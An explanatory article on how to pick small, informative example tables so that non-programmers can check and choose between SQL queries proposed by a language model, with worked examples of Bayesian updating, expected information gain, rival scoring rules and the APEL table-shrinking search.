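# Choosing informative examples so that non-experts can check model outputs

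## What does it mean to check a model's output through examples?

Language models write programs for people who cannot read code. These people can still check a program by running it on a small case where they know what the result should be. When a model has proposed several programs for the same request, a well-chosen case can also help them decide which to keep, because the programs give different results and the person can recognise the right one.

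The best-studied case is the database query. A database holds tables, and a query is a short instruction, usually in the language SQL, for picking out rows of those tables and working something out from them. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, illustrate the idea with the request "How old is the youngest person?" Suppose that a model offers two queries for it (both queries and the table below are simplified illustrations):

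- Query A: `SELECT MIN(age) FROM people`
- Query B: `SELECT age FROM people ORDER BY birth_date LIMIT 1`

Query A finds the smallest number in the age column. Query B sorts the people by date of birth and returns the age of whoever comes first. A person who knows no SQL has no way to choose between them, and B might fool someone who knows a little, since birth dates do have to do with age and the query does keep exactly one person. But the sorting starts from the earliest date, so B finds the oldest person. Now run both on this table:

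| Member no. | Name | Born | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | March 2003 | 23 |
| 2 | Chloe | January 2005 | 21 |
| 3 | Ben | June 2007 | 19 |

Query A returns 19 and query B returns 23. Someone who doesn't know SQL can still see that the youngest person is Ben, who is 19. By choosing 19, they select query A without looking at it.

The person who answers is the *rater*, and a *non-expert* is a rater who could not judge the output by reading it. A *seed model* generates the possible queries, called *candidates*, and gives each one a *prior*, its starting probability of being correct. One simple way to get priors is to sample the model many times and count how often each query appears. (Zhong and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI code model that newer ones have since replaced, but any model that writes SQL could work.) An *example* is a concrete input, here a filled-in table, on which a computer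 runs the candidates. It is a *distinguishing example* if at least two candidates give different results on it. A table with only one person would not distinguish A from B, because both would return the same age.

The same difficulty arises wherever people supervise AI systems. Developers train models partly on human preferences, which they collect by showing a rater two outputs and asking which is better. If the rater cannot tell, the preference carries little information about which output is correct. It may instead reflect which one looks more convincing, in which case training on it would reward outputs for looking convincing. Research on *scalable oversight* studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly, or can check only with great effort or expense, and Zhong and colleagues connect their method to it. In their method, the rater knows what "youngest"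 means and the computer runs the queries. The rater judges only the query's results on the tables shown, not the query itself, so the check depends heavily on which tables are chosen.

### The question loop

With two candidates, one table can be enough. With more, the checking becomes a loop. Add a query C, which takes "youngest" to mean the newest entry and returns the age of the member with the highest number. On the table above that member is Ben, so C returns 19 as well, for the wrong reason. Let the priors be 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. One round then goes like this:

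1. The seed model proposes the candidates and their priors.
2. A search program picks an example on which the candidates differ, preferably a small one.
3. The computer runs every candidate on the example and groups those with the same result: A and C with 19, B with 23.
4. The rater sees the request, the table and the two numbers, and picks a number.
5. The computer raises the probability of the candidates that gave this number and lowers the others.
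6. The loop returns to step 2, unless one candidate is now probable enough, no example separates the ones that remain, or the budget of questions has run out.

Step 5 is Bayes' rule. Write P(c) for the prior of candidate c, and P(a | c) for the probability that the rater gives answer a if c is the correct candidate. The new probability of c, its *posterior*, is

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(a \mid c')\,P(c')}$$

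Suppose the rater picks the right number nine times out of ten. The answer 19 then raises A from 50% to about 68% and C from 20% to 27%, and lowers B from 30% to under 5%. If the rater never made mistakes, B would drop to zero and the rule would amount to eliminating candidates.

A and C are both still plausible, so the loop needs another table. One option is a table whose three members, in order of joining, are 31, 24 and 40 years old. Query A returns 24. Queries B and C both return 40, because the member aged 40 is both the oldest and the newest. If the rater picks 24, A's probability rises to about 95% and the loop can probably stop.

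If this second table had come first, the single answer 24 would have raised A's probability to 90%. Both tables are distinguishing examples, but the second splits the starting probability 50/50, while the first splits it 70/30. The search program has to choose a table without the information that A is correct, so it compares tables by averaging over the answers the rater might give. The usual measure is *expected information gain*, the average fall in uncertainty about which candidate is correct.

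Experimenters often replace the person in step 4 with a *simulated rater*, a program that runs a known correct query for each request on the example and answers accordingly. This is inexpensive and tests how well the tables were chosen, but not how well people can use them, because a program that runs the correct query never misreads a table or misunderstands the request.

### Two senses of "informative"

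The word *informative* has two uses in this field, which are easy to confuse because their mathematics is similar. Suppose a company has ten thousand requests without correct queries and enough money to label five hundred. It would want to label the five hundred that would most improve its model. This is the usual problem of *active learning*, in which the learning system chooses the cases that people label. In active learning, an informative item is one whose label gives the model information about all the other items.

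In the youngest-person case, the request is fixed and the only choice is which table to show. A table is informative if the answer helps a lot in identifying the correct candidate, even if no model learns from it. From here on, an informative example is one that distinguishes between candidates for a single request.

A classic rule of active learning still applies here. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models on the same data and then asking for the label of an input on which they disagree most, ideally one that half of them class as positive and half as negative. In its simplest test, a player guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 and is told "higher" or "lower" after each guess. A player who always guesses the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time and gains one bit from every reply. For a player who guesses at random over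 the whole range, most guesses soon land outside the remaining interval, where the reply adds no information. The error falls exponentially with the number of guesses for the first player, but only as an inverse power of that number for the second. In the loop, the candidate queries act as the committee and the tables as the guesses, so the rule is to show a table that splits the candidates' probability evenly. Seung and colleagues showed the rule's benefit for only two toy models and left open how far it generalises.

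### Where the idea comes from

Asking people about results instead of programs is older than language models. In *programming by example* a user gives a few inputs with the outputs they want, and software searches for a program that fits. The best-known product is FlashFill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013. The trouble is that a few examples fit many programs. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, give a case in which the user wants "323-708-7700" to become "(323) 708-7700". That leaves open what should happen to "555.988.0139": does the dot stay, or does it turn into a hyphen? (This user wants it to stay, and needs a second example to get that across.)

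On a small spreadsheet, the user can look over the outputs and correct a wrong one, but on a large one this is cumbersome or impossible. Le and colleagues observed that reading the program instead did not give users enough confidence, even when they could program, partly because the programs were hard to read and partly because users were unsure what they wanted in odd cases they had not seen. Their solution was a component that analyses the remaining candidate programs and asks the user the questions that would best distinguish between them.

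Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, had by then worked out how to find such questions. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, combined learning from examples with constraint solvers to build small programs without loops and to work out what disguised malicious code does. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, give the definition of a *distinguishing input* that this line of work relies on. The learner has a program that fits all the examples so far and queries whether a different program also fits them. If one does, the reply contains that program and an input on which the two differ. A separate query then gets the correct output for that input, which rules out at least one of the two programs. This is useful when checking a whole program against its specification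 takes a lot of work, because that check can wait until only one program fits. Jha and Seshia assume that every reply is correct, which is reasonable for a solver but optimistic when a person is answering.

In the earlier work closest to the youngest-person example, *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) asked crowd workers the questions. They had questions about Wikipedia tables, with the right answers, and wanted the programs that would compute those answers. Their search found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer, many of them by luck. For example, the right answer to "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" was Thailand, and a program that looked up the row with the longest time also returned Thailand.

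To find the programs that had reached the right answer by luck, Pasupat and Liang made 30 altered tables for each question by resampling the cells within each column, chose the five whose answers would be most informative, and asked crowd workers for the answers. With a simulated rater, the five chosen tables left a single group of equivalent programs for 32.7% of the questions, against 22.6% for five random tables. Pasupat and Liang note in a footnote that "informative" here means giving partial information about one question, whereas ordinary active learning seeks information about a model's parameters.

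They assumed that all groups of programs were equally likely beforehand and that the answers were accurate. Zhong and colleagues instead started with a language model's priors and reweighted them after each answer. They tested this method with people who cannot program.

### What the approach needs

The loop can select a correct candidate only if one is in its list. The share of requests for which the list contains one is the *candidate ceiling*, and no selection method can beat it. Pasupat and Liang checked their search against programs they had written by hand for the first 300 questions. It could produce the correct program for 76% of the questions, compared with 53.5% for an earlier system. For the remaining 24%, even perfect tables and perfect raters would not have produced the correct program. This failure is also hard to notice from inside the loop. If the list contains only B and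 C, the rater has to choose between two wrong ages, and the loop will still rank one of the two candidates first unless the question has a "none of these" option.

There also has to be a small example on which the candidates give different results. Sometimes the lack of one does no harm. A query that sorts by birth date with the latest date first gives the same result as A on every table with complete and accurate ages and dates, so either query will do. The lack of one is a problem when two queries differ only on tables that are very large or that the search never tries. When Pasupat and Liang repeated their grouping with 300 altered tables instead of 30, 5% of the programs split off from groups in which they had looked equivalent. That is a small share, but their tables were all variations on one original, so programs that differ only on some other kind of table would have stayed together.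 The tables also have to be small enough for a rater to check, because scanning hundreds of rows for the lowest age is the work the rater wanted the computer to do.

The last requirement is a rater who knows the right result on the example. In the 2016 study, crowd workers' answers to 177 questions eliminated every program in 11.3% of cases and the correct group in 9%. Some of these failures were simple mistakes. Others arose because the altered tables could contain impossible data, such as people who had died before they were born, or because workers understood the question differently once the data had changed. Keeping programs that conflicted with one answer out of five reduced the cases where every program was eliminated to 3%, but it also reduced the share of wrong programs eliminated from 92.1% to 78%. Reweighting handles this trade-off more gradually, since an answer that may be mistaken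 lowers a candidate's probability without removing it.

How much a rater must know depends on the request. Anyone who can read a table can check the age of the youngest person in it. Checking the tax due on a sale requires knowing the tax rules, so an accountant who doesn't know SQL may well be a better rater than a programmer.

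## How is the informativeness of an example measured?

When a table can produce only two results and the rater makes no mistakes, a good rule is to show a table that splits the candidates' probability evenly. With three or four results, or a rater who sometimes errs, "evenly" is too vague to rank tables, so the search program needs to score each one. The usual score is expected information gain, which is based on entropy.

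The youngest-person request can serve again, with one more candidate. As before, query A correctly returns the lowest age, query B the age of the oldest member and query C the age of the newest. The added query D returns the age of the longest-standing member. Let the priors be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose the search program is considering three tables:

| Table | Ages, in order of joining | A (0.4) | B (0.3) | C (0.2) | D (0.1) |
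|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40, 24, 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Y | 19, 31, 40 | 19 | 40 | 40 | 19 |
| Z | 30, 19, 45, 30 | 19 | 45 | 30 | 30 |

Table X separates A from the rest, Y separates A and D from B and C, and Z gives three different results.

### Entropy and the Bayesian update

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain it is which candidate is correct:

$$H(P) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(c)}$$

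Here c runs over the candidates and P(c) is the current probability of candidate c. The logarithm is the surprise of learning that c is correct. It is 0 bits for a candidate that was certain, 1 bit for one at 50%, and 3.3 bits for one at 10%. Entropy is the average surprise. For the four queries it is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.85 bits. It would be 2 bits if the four queries were equally likely, and 0 if one of them were certain.

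The candidates in this sum should differ in what they do, not just in how they are written. If the seed model had written query A in two equivalent ways, with probability 0.2 each, the entropy would be 2.25 bits, and no table could remove the extra 0.4 bits. Zhong and colleagues therefore merged queries that returned the same results on 1,000 random databases and used the 16 most frequent groups as candidates.

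Each answer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. The update uses the *rater error model* $P(a \mid c, x)$, the probability that the rater gives answer a on example x if c is the correct candidate. For a perfect rater, it is 1 when c returns a on x and 0 otherwise. Updating this way assumes that a mistake in one round doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely, which is doubtful if the rater has misunderstood the request itself.

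### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of an example x is the average fall in entropy over the answers the rater might give:

$$IG(x) = H(P) - \sum_{a} P(a \mid x)\, H\big(P(\cdot \mid a, x)\big), \qquad P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(a \mid c, x)$$

Here $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability of hearing answer a, and $P(\cdot \mid a, x)$ is the posterior that would follow from it.

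With table X, a perfect rater picks 24 with probability 0.4, which leaves only A and an entropy of zero. The rater picks 40 with probability 0.6, which leaves B, C and D with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and an entropy of 1.46 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 bits, so the gain is 1.85 − 0.88 = 0.97 bits.

When answers are error-free, the gain is simpler to calculate because it equals the entropy of the answer. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a study of which inputs to ask users about in programming by example, uses this shortcut. The correct candidate determines what a perfect rater will say, so any uncertainty about the answer is part of the uncertainty about the candidate, and hearing the answer removes that part. The best question is therefore the one whose answer is hardest to predict. For table X, the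 answer probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, which again gives 0.97 bits. Table Y splits 0.5 and 0.5, for 1.00 bit, and table Z splits 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for 1.57 bits.

A table has zero gain if all the candidates agree on it, as they do when it has only one member. Then $P(a \mid c, x)$ has the same value for every c, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the posterior equals the prior whatever the rater answers. This holds even if the rater is perfectly reliable.

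A question with k possible answers yields at most log₂ k bits, so a table with two possible results can yield at most one bit, which table Y already does. Removing all 1.85 bits of uncertainty with such tables therefore takes at least 1.85 questions on average.

### Allowing for mistakes

With a fallible rater, some of the unpredictability of the answer comes from the rater's mistakes, and this part carries no information about the candidates. The gain is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain even if the correct candidate were known:

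$$IG(x) = H(a \mid x) - \sum_c P(c)\,H(a \mid c, x)$$

Zhong and colleagues chose tables for their human raters by assuming that a rater answers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the results at random, possibly the right one. They later fitted error rates to the actual answers. Under the original assumption, a rater choosing between two results (leaving out any "none of these" option) picks the right one 85% of the time. With three results, the rater picks the right one 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time.

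If a rater guesses three times in ten, table Y falls from 1.00 bit to 1.00 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits, and table X falls to 0.38. Table Z falls from 1.57 bits to 1.58 − 0.92 = 0.66. Every table loses more than half of its information, but Z remains clearly the best. This assumes that people guess equally often on all three. If the longer table and the extra option made the rater guess about 46% of the time on Z, but still 30% on Y, Z would be no more informative than Y.

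Now suppose the program shows table Z and the rater picks 19, the result of query A. Multiplying each prior by the probability of this answer gives:

| Query | Prior | Probability of answering 19 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. Entropy drops from 1.85 to 0.86 bits, a fall of 0.99, which is more than the expected 0.66. The answer 30 would have helped much less, leaving 1.70 bits, because C and D both return 30 and it would not have distinguished between them.

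A particular answer can increase the entropy, although the expected gain is never negative. For example, if the program shows table Y next and the rater picks 40, contradicting the previous answer, the probability of A drops from 84% to 52% and the entropy rises back to 1.55 bits.

### Other measures

Information gain depends on the priors, and some researchers prefer to do without them. Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, score a question by the share of candidates that it eliminates under the least helpful answer:

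$$\frac{N - \max_a N_a}{N}$$

N is the number of remaining candidates and $N_a$ is the number that give result a. Table X scores 1/4, since the answer 40 eliminates only query A. Tables Y and Z both score 1/2. The score depends only on the largest group, so Z scores no higher than Y even though it also separates A from B.

The *split ratio* is for yes/no questions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, use it in TiCoder, a tool that shows the user a test (an input with a claimed output) and asks whether the program they want should pass it. If $N^+$ candidates pass the test and $N^-$ fail it, the score is

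$$\frac{\min(N^+, N^-)}{\max(N^+, N^-)}$$

An even split scores 1, and a test that every candidate passes scores 0. Table X scores 1/3 and table Y scores 1. For table Z, the score depends on the claimed output. The claim "the answer is 30" splits the queries two against two and scores 1, while "the answer is 19" splits them one against three and scores 1/3. Information gain ranks these two claims in the opposite order. With a perfect rater, the claim of 19 yields 0.97 bits because it splits the probability 0.4 to 0.6, while the claim of 30 yields only 0.88 bits because it splits the probability 0.3 to 0.7.

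An incorrect test can still be informative. Fakhoury and colleagues give an example with three candidate programs and three tests, only one of which is correct. The correct test scores 0 because all three programs pass it. The two incorrect tests score 1/2 each, because a user who answers "no" to one eliminates the programs that pass it.

Another option keeps the priors but drops the logarithm. In *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) build database queries by asking programmers to accept or reject one piece at a time. They choose the question that eliminates the most candidates on average, weighting each candidate by its probability. For a perfect rater, this score is one minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which gives 0.48 for table X, 0.50 for Y and 0.66 for Z. Information gain ranks the tables in the same order.

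All these measures treat every confusion between candidates as equally serious. Often some mistakes cost more than others, and an appendix by Zhong and colleagues proposes measuring the *expected fall in task loss* instead, though they left trying it to future work. Let L(ĉ, c) be the cost of keeping candidate ĉ when c is correct, for instance the share of realistic tables on which the two give different results. The lowest expected loss available under the current probabilities is

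$$R(P) = \min_{\hat c} \sum_c P(c)\,L(\hat c, c)$$

and the value of an example is R(P) minus the average of R over the posteriors that its answers would bring. This is the formula for information gain with loss in place of entropy.

Suppose that in real clubs the newest member is usually the youngest and the longest-standing member is usually the oldest. Confusing A with C then costs only 0.1, as does confusing B with D, and say that any other confusion costs 1. Before any question the best choice is A, with an expected loss of 0.3 + 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.42. Consider a table W with ages 40, 31 and 19, on which A and C return 19 while B and D return 40. A perfect rater's answer to W leaves only cheap confusions, and the expected loss falls to 0.03. The measures compare as follows, with a perfect rater except where stated:

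| Table | Gain (bits) | Gain with 30% guessing | Worst-case elimination | Best split ratio | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.21 |
| Y | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Z | 1.57 | 0.66 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| W | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.39 |

Table Z provides much more information than the others, but W is better for someone who only wants a query that usually works. Table Y beats X on every measure except task loss, where Y ranks last because each of its answers leaves two queries that would cause a large loss if confused.

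Measures that count candidates and measures that weight them by probability can rank examples differently when the priors are very uneven. Suppose there are ten candidates, one at 90% and the others sharing the remaining 10% equally. A table that separates the favourite from the other nine has a worst-case elimination of only 1/10 but an expected information gain of 0.47 bits. A table that splits the candidates five against five has a worst-case elimination of 1/2 and a gain of 0.31 bits. The first table is better if the seed model's 90% is accurate, but the even split is safer if that figure is badly wrong, because it eliminates half the candidates whatever the answer.

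### A comparison of selection rules

Barnaby and colleagues tested this kind of choice on programs that contain neural networks, such as one that finds everyone holding a baseball bat in a set of photos and crops the pictures around them. They used 112 tasks in image editing, image search and arithmetic on pictures of digits. A task began with about 1,500 candidate programs and 800 possible questions on average, and a simulated rater answered from the known correct program and labels. The rules being compared were worst-case elimination, expected elimination and picking a question at random. The average number of questions before the remaining programs were indistinguishable was:

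| Tasks | Worst-case | Expected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing | 5.0 | 6.3 | 113.4 |
| Image search | 6.4 | 6.5 | 145.8 |
| Digit arithmetic | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| All | 4.9 | 7.9 | 93.9 |

Choosing questions deliberately made a large difference here, much larger than in the 2016 study of altered Wikipedia tables, where five random tables already provided much of the benefit. The gap between the two deliberate rules is smaller and comes mostly from the arithmetic tasks. In image search they nearly tied. The expected rule was also slower, taking 26.8 seconds of computation per question compared with 5.5 for the other rule.

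It is a little surprising that the rule with more information did worse. Barnaby and colleagues attribute this to neural networks that sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence, which steered the expected rule towards misleading questions. The probabilities in that rule were the networks' confidence in each possible answer, and the candidate programs had no priors. So the experiment did not test expected information gain with a language model's priors, and it can't show that worst-case elimination would beat it for database queries. It does show that an average can be misleading when the probabilities behind it are inaccurate, and a seed model's priors can be inaccurate too. Worst-case elimination has a different weakness. If a rater makes one mistake, strict elimination permanently discards the correct program, and a simulated rater with perfect answers would never expose this problem.

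### Choosing one question at a time

All of these rules are *greedy*, meaning that they pick the question that scores best now, regardless of which questions could follow it. This can give a worse result even with four candidates and a perfect rater. Suppose the only tables available are X, Y, W and V. Table V has ages 19, 40 and 19, and query B returns 40 on it while the other queries return 19. Information gain picks Y first, at 1.00 bit. Whatever the answer, two queries remain and one more table separates them, so the total is always two questions.

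Starting with X looks slightly worse, at 0.97 bits, but it identifies A immediately 40% of the time. Otherwise, table V comes next and separates B from C and D, and the rater sees a third table only if B is ruled out. The rater therefore answers 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 questions on average. The greedy rule doesn't choose X because it is based only on how much uncertainty the first answer would remove.

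Planning the whole sequence would avoid such losses, but a plan has to specify the next question for every possible history of answers, so the number of possible plans grows very quickly. Tiwari and colleagues point out that finding the plan with the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. For this reason, Bastani and colleagues also settled for the greedy choice.

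There is a limit to how badly the greedy choice can do. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, analysed the rule of always splitting the remaining probability as evenly as possible, which for two-result questions and a perfect rater is the same as maximising information gain. Their proof rests on diminishing returns: on average, a question eliminates no more probability if it comes later than if it comes earlier. If OPT is the average number of questions under the best possible plan and $p_{\min}$ is the prior of the least likely candidate, the greedy rule needs on average at most

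$$\text{OPT} \times \left(\ln \frac{1}{p_{\min}} + 1\right)^2$$

questions. For the four queries $p_{\min}$ is 0.1 and the factor is about 10.9. The actual ratio was 2 to 1.9. The guarantee is useful mainly because the factor grows slowly as lists get longer, and it says little about any particular short list.

Golovin and Krause originally claimed a bound with a single logarithm, rather than a squared one, for a more general problem in which questions "cover" some target amount at minimum cost. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) recounts that their proof contained an error and that the corrected version gave only the squared logarithm. The 2022 paper then proved a single-logarithm bound, and *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) gives the established factor as 4(1 + ln Q), where Q is the amount to be covered. For the narrower task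 of identifying one candidate through yes/no questions, Golovin and Krause credit earlier single-logarithm bounds to Kosaraju and colleagues (1999) and Dasgupta (2004).

The bound for identifying the correct candidate assumes that it is on the list and that every answer is right. The bound also averages over the priors as though they were accurate. Golovin and Krause write that finding methods robust to incorrect priors is a source of open problems.

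## How are small, informative examples found?

The search program has to supply the tables for scoring. It cannot try every possible table because there are far too many, even among those short enough for a rater to read.

Examples can be taken from existing data or built for each request. Spider, a public collection of English requests with matching SQL queries, includes a sample database for each subject area. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong and colleagues used 524 requests and a simulated rater to compare these databases with the ones their method, APEL, builds for each request. The Spider databases held 33,295 records on average, far too many for a person to check, while APEL's held about 10 records per request in total, across all the questions the rater was asked.

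The original database is also a single fixed example, so if two candidate queries return the same result on it, a second question about it can't tell them apart. In the simulation, one question about the original database led to the right query for 86% of requests. One question about one of APEL's small databases did so for 81%, and up to three questions did so for 91%. A small database therefore gives less information per question, but the extra questions more than compensate.

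Existing data work better when a single row is a complete example. In the spreadsheet tasks that Tiwari and colleagues studied, the tool picks a row from the user's own file and prompts the user for the correct output. To avoid scoring every row, it groups rows that have similar inputs and similar outputs from the candidate programs, then scores a few rows from the groups. A database query, however, takes a whole database as its input, so a person or program has to build a small one.

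### The cat-and-dog example

One of Spider's requests is "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." Here are two candidates, simplified to use a single table:

- Query E: `SELECT first_name FROM pets WHERE kind = 'cat' INTERSECT SELECT first_name FROM pets WHERE kind = 'dog'`
- Query F: `SELECT DISTINCT first_name FROM pets WHERE kind = 'cat' AND student_no IN (SELECT student_no FROM pets WHERE kind = 'dog')`

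Query E lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, and keeps the names that are on both lists. Query F looks for cat owners who also own a dog. As long as every student has a different first name, the two queries return the same thing. Zhong and colleagues note that even experts find it hard to choose between such queries by reading them. Two records are enough to expose the error:

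| Student no. | First name | Last name | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Jones | dog |
| 2 | Alice | Smith | cat |

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| E | Alice |
| F | no result |

Neither Alice owns both animals, so a rater who reads the table will reject the answer "Alice", and query E with it.

### Generating and shrinking

A program that made up tiny tables at random would rarely come across this one. Suppose that each student has one pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and one of 100 equally common first names. Two random students then expose the error only one time in 200. A hundred random students, however, form about 2,500 pairs of a cat owner and a dog owner, and about 25 of those pairs share a first name. APEL therefore starts with large databases, where such coincidences are common, and removes records afterwards:

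1. Generate many large random databases that fit the schema (the description of the tables, their columns and the links between them). Keep the one with the highest expected information gain. Software testers call this kind of random generation *fuzzing*.
2. Remove a random 5% of the records. If the gain falls, put them back and try a different 5%, up to 20 times. If all 20 attempts lower the gain, accept the best of them and carry on.
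3. Repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds. Among all the databases of at most 30 records that came up on the way, keep the one with the highest gain, or the smallest of these if there is a tie.
4. Run the procedure three times and keep the best result.
5. Remove any tables and columns that none of the candidates mention.

Reducing 1,000 records to fewer than 30 takes about 70 rounds. Most early deletions preserve the difference, because the database contains many pairs like the two Alices. Retries become important later. If 20 records are left and the difference depends on two of them, removing one record at random eliminates the difference one time in ten, but 20 such failures in a row are practically impossible.

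Accepting a loss in step 2 can help the search reach a smaller example. Suppose two queries are meant to answer "Are there at least as many cats as dogs?", but one wrongly returns "no" when the numbers are equal. With five cats and five dogs, the queries give different answers. Removing any single animal makes them agree, while removing one of each keeps the difference. A search that stopped at the first loss would be stuck with ten records, but this one can remove a cat in one round and a dog in the next.

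Independent evidence supports starting with a large database. Miao, Roy and Yang (2019), in *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples*, ran database students' queries alongside correct ones on test databases of different sizes. They caught 111 wrong queries with 1,000 records, 167 with 4,000 and 170 with 100,000. So a starting database of 1,000 records may miss many errors, and the shrinking step can't recover a difference in results that the starting database didn't produce.

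The search isn't guaranteed to find the most informative table under the limit, or the smallest equally informative one. It only removes records, so it can't combine useful ones from two random databases. But its settings seem to matter little. When Zhong and colleagues removed 20% of the records at a time instead of 5%, or ran the procedure fewer times, accuracy with the simulated rater stayed at 91% and the average number of questions changed by at most 0.05. When they raised the size limit from 15 records to 30, the average size was still 10 records.

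Finding such small tables takes a lot of computing. Zhong and colleagues roughly estimate that finding one table can take several minutes, and that their simulation took about 240 hours of processor time, or 27 minutes per request. People won't wait minutes for each question, so the researchers prepared the tables in advance for their study with human raters. This requires more tables, because the best second table depends on the answer to the first. With six possible results per question, three rounds could require 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 tables for one request. Preparing tables for 240 requests took about 100 hours of processor time. The program reached its 40-minute limit on seven of them, mostly in one subject area with a very large sample database.

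### Keeping the tables natural

A table can be short and informative and still confuse people. Random text in the cells makes it hard to tell what a column is about. Even sensible values can combine into nonsense, such as a row that puts the United States in Asia. To reduce these problems, APEL copies its cell values from the sample database, with at most a small change such as adding 1 to a number. Where possible, it also follows three further rules:

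- If a column of the sample database has no repeated values, the new table should have none there either.
- The search should start from the sample database instead of a random one.
- The table should have at most 15 records.

If no table with positive gain satisfies all three rules, the program tries other combinations of them in a fixed order, relaxing the size limit first and the rule about repeats last. In the cat-and-dog case, for example, the rule about repeats forbids the table with two Alices if every student in the sample database has a different first name. The program can then find that table only after dropping the rule.

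Small tables cause two more problems. First, the requested value often doesn't exist. If nobody belongs to section A, for example, the age of its youngest member is undefined, which SQL shows as NULL. Second, part of the request can be redundant, such as "youngest" when section A has only one member, and a rater may wonder whether there is a trick.

Zhong and colleagues handle both problems by adding improbable queries to the list of candidates while the program searches. One returns NULL on every table and gets a probability of 1/16. The others are "neighbours" of the real candidates, made by deleting an operation such as `MIN` or a condition such as "in section A". The added queries are meant to raise the score of tables where the real candidates return something other than NULL and each operation affects the result.

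Suppose the request is "How old is the youngest person from section A?" and there are two equally likely candidates, one returning the lowest age in section A and the other the lowest age of all. Add the NULL query and one neighbour, which lists every age in section A, with a probability of 1/16 each. (The value for the neighbour is an assumption for this illustration.) The real candidates then have 7/16 each. With a perfect rater, three possible tables compare as follows:

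| Members (section, age) | Lowest in A | Lowest of all | Gain, real candidates only | Gain with added queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia (B, 23) | no result | 23 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Eren (A, 26), Mia (B, 23) | 26 | 23 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Eren (A, 26), Kai (A, 30), Mia (B, 23) | 26 | 23 | 1.00 | 1.54 |

Without the added queries, all three tables tie at one bit, so the smallest is chosen, even though it is the worst one to show a person. Adding the queries changes the choice to the third table. That table has people in section A, and because there are two of them, the neighbouring query returns a list of ages while the correct query returns a single age.

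This steering gives up some information about the real candidates. Suppose that only the NULL query is added, and compare two other tables. The first splits the real candidates evenly, but half of them return NULL. The second splits them 70/30, and none return NULL. The program picks the second because it scores 1.16 and the first scores 1.00, even though the second provides only 0.88 bits about the real candidates and the first provides 1 bit. Losing that information is worthwhile if an empty result would have made raters guess more often.

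Some odd tables still get through. APEL found one on which sorting people from oldest to youngest gave different results by birth date and by age, because some people's ages and birth dates in Spider's sample database contradicted each other. Zhong and colleagues suggest using the sample data or column names to infer the unstated rules that link columns, although a rule inferred from faulty data could be faulty too.

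The number of records is also a crude measure of effort because it ignores how hard the arithmetic is. One question in their study required adding 170,115 and 50,456. They propose estimating effort from the mental steps a question requires and choosing the table with the most information per unit of effort, but leave this for future work.

### Smallest counterexamples and constraint solvers

The shrinking step takes its idea from Miao and colleagues, who solved a narrower problem exactly. They start with two queries and a database D on which the results differ, and look for the smallest part of D on which they still differ:

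$$\min_{D' \subseteq D} |D'| \quad \text{such that} \quad Q_1(D') \neq Q_2(D')$$

In their example, the correct query finds students registered for exactly one computer science course, and a student's wrong query finds those registered for one or more. Mary takes two such courses, so only the wrong query returns her. The method traces which records each result depends on. Both queries need Mary's student record, but the wrong one also needs at least one of her two course registrations, while the correct one needs exactly one. The results therefore differ on Mary only if all three records are present. When the conditions are more complex, a *constraint solver*, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for the solution with the fewest records.

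On a database of 100,000 records, this produced counterexamples with an average of 3.52 records in 3.8 seconds. That is much faster than APEL's search, and because every record comes from the original database, the values and the links between them look familiar. The tool also pleased its users: 69.4% of the students who answered a survey agreed that the counterexamples helped them understand or fix their mistakes. (These students were learning to write queries, and they saw the correct result next to their own.)

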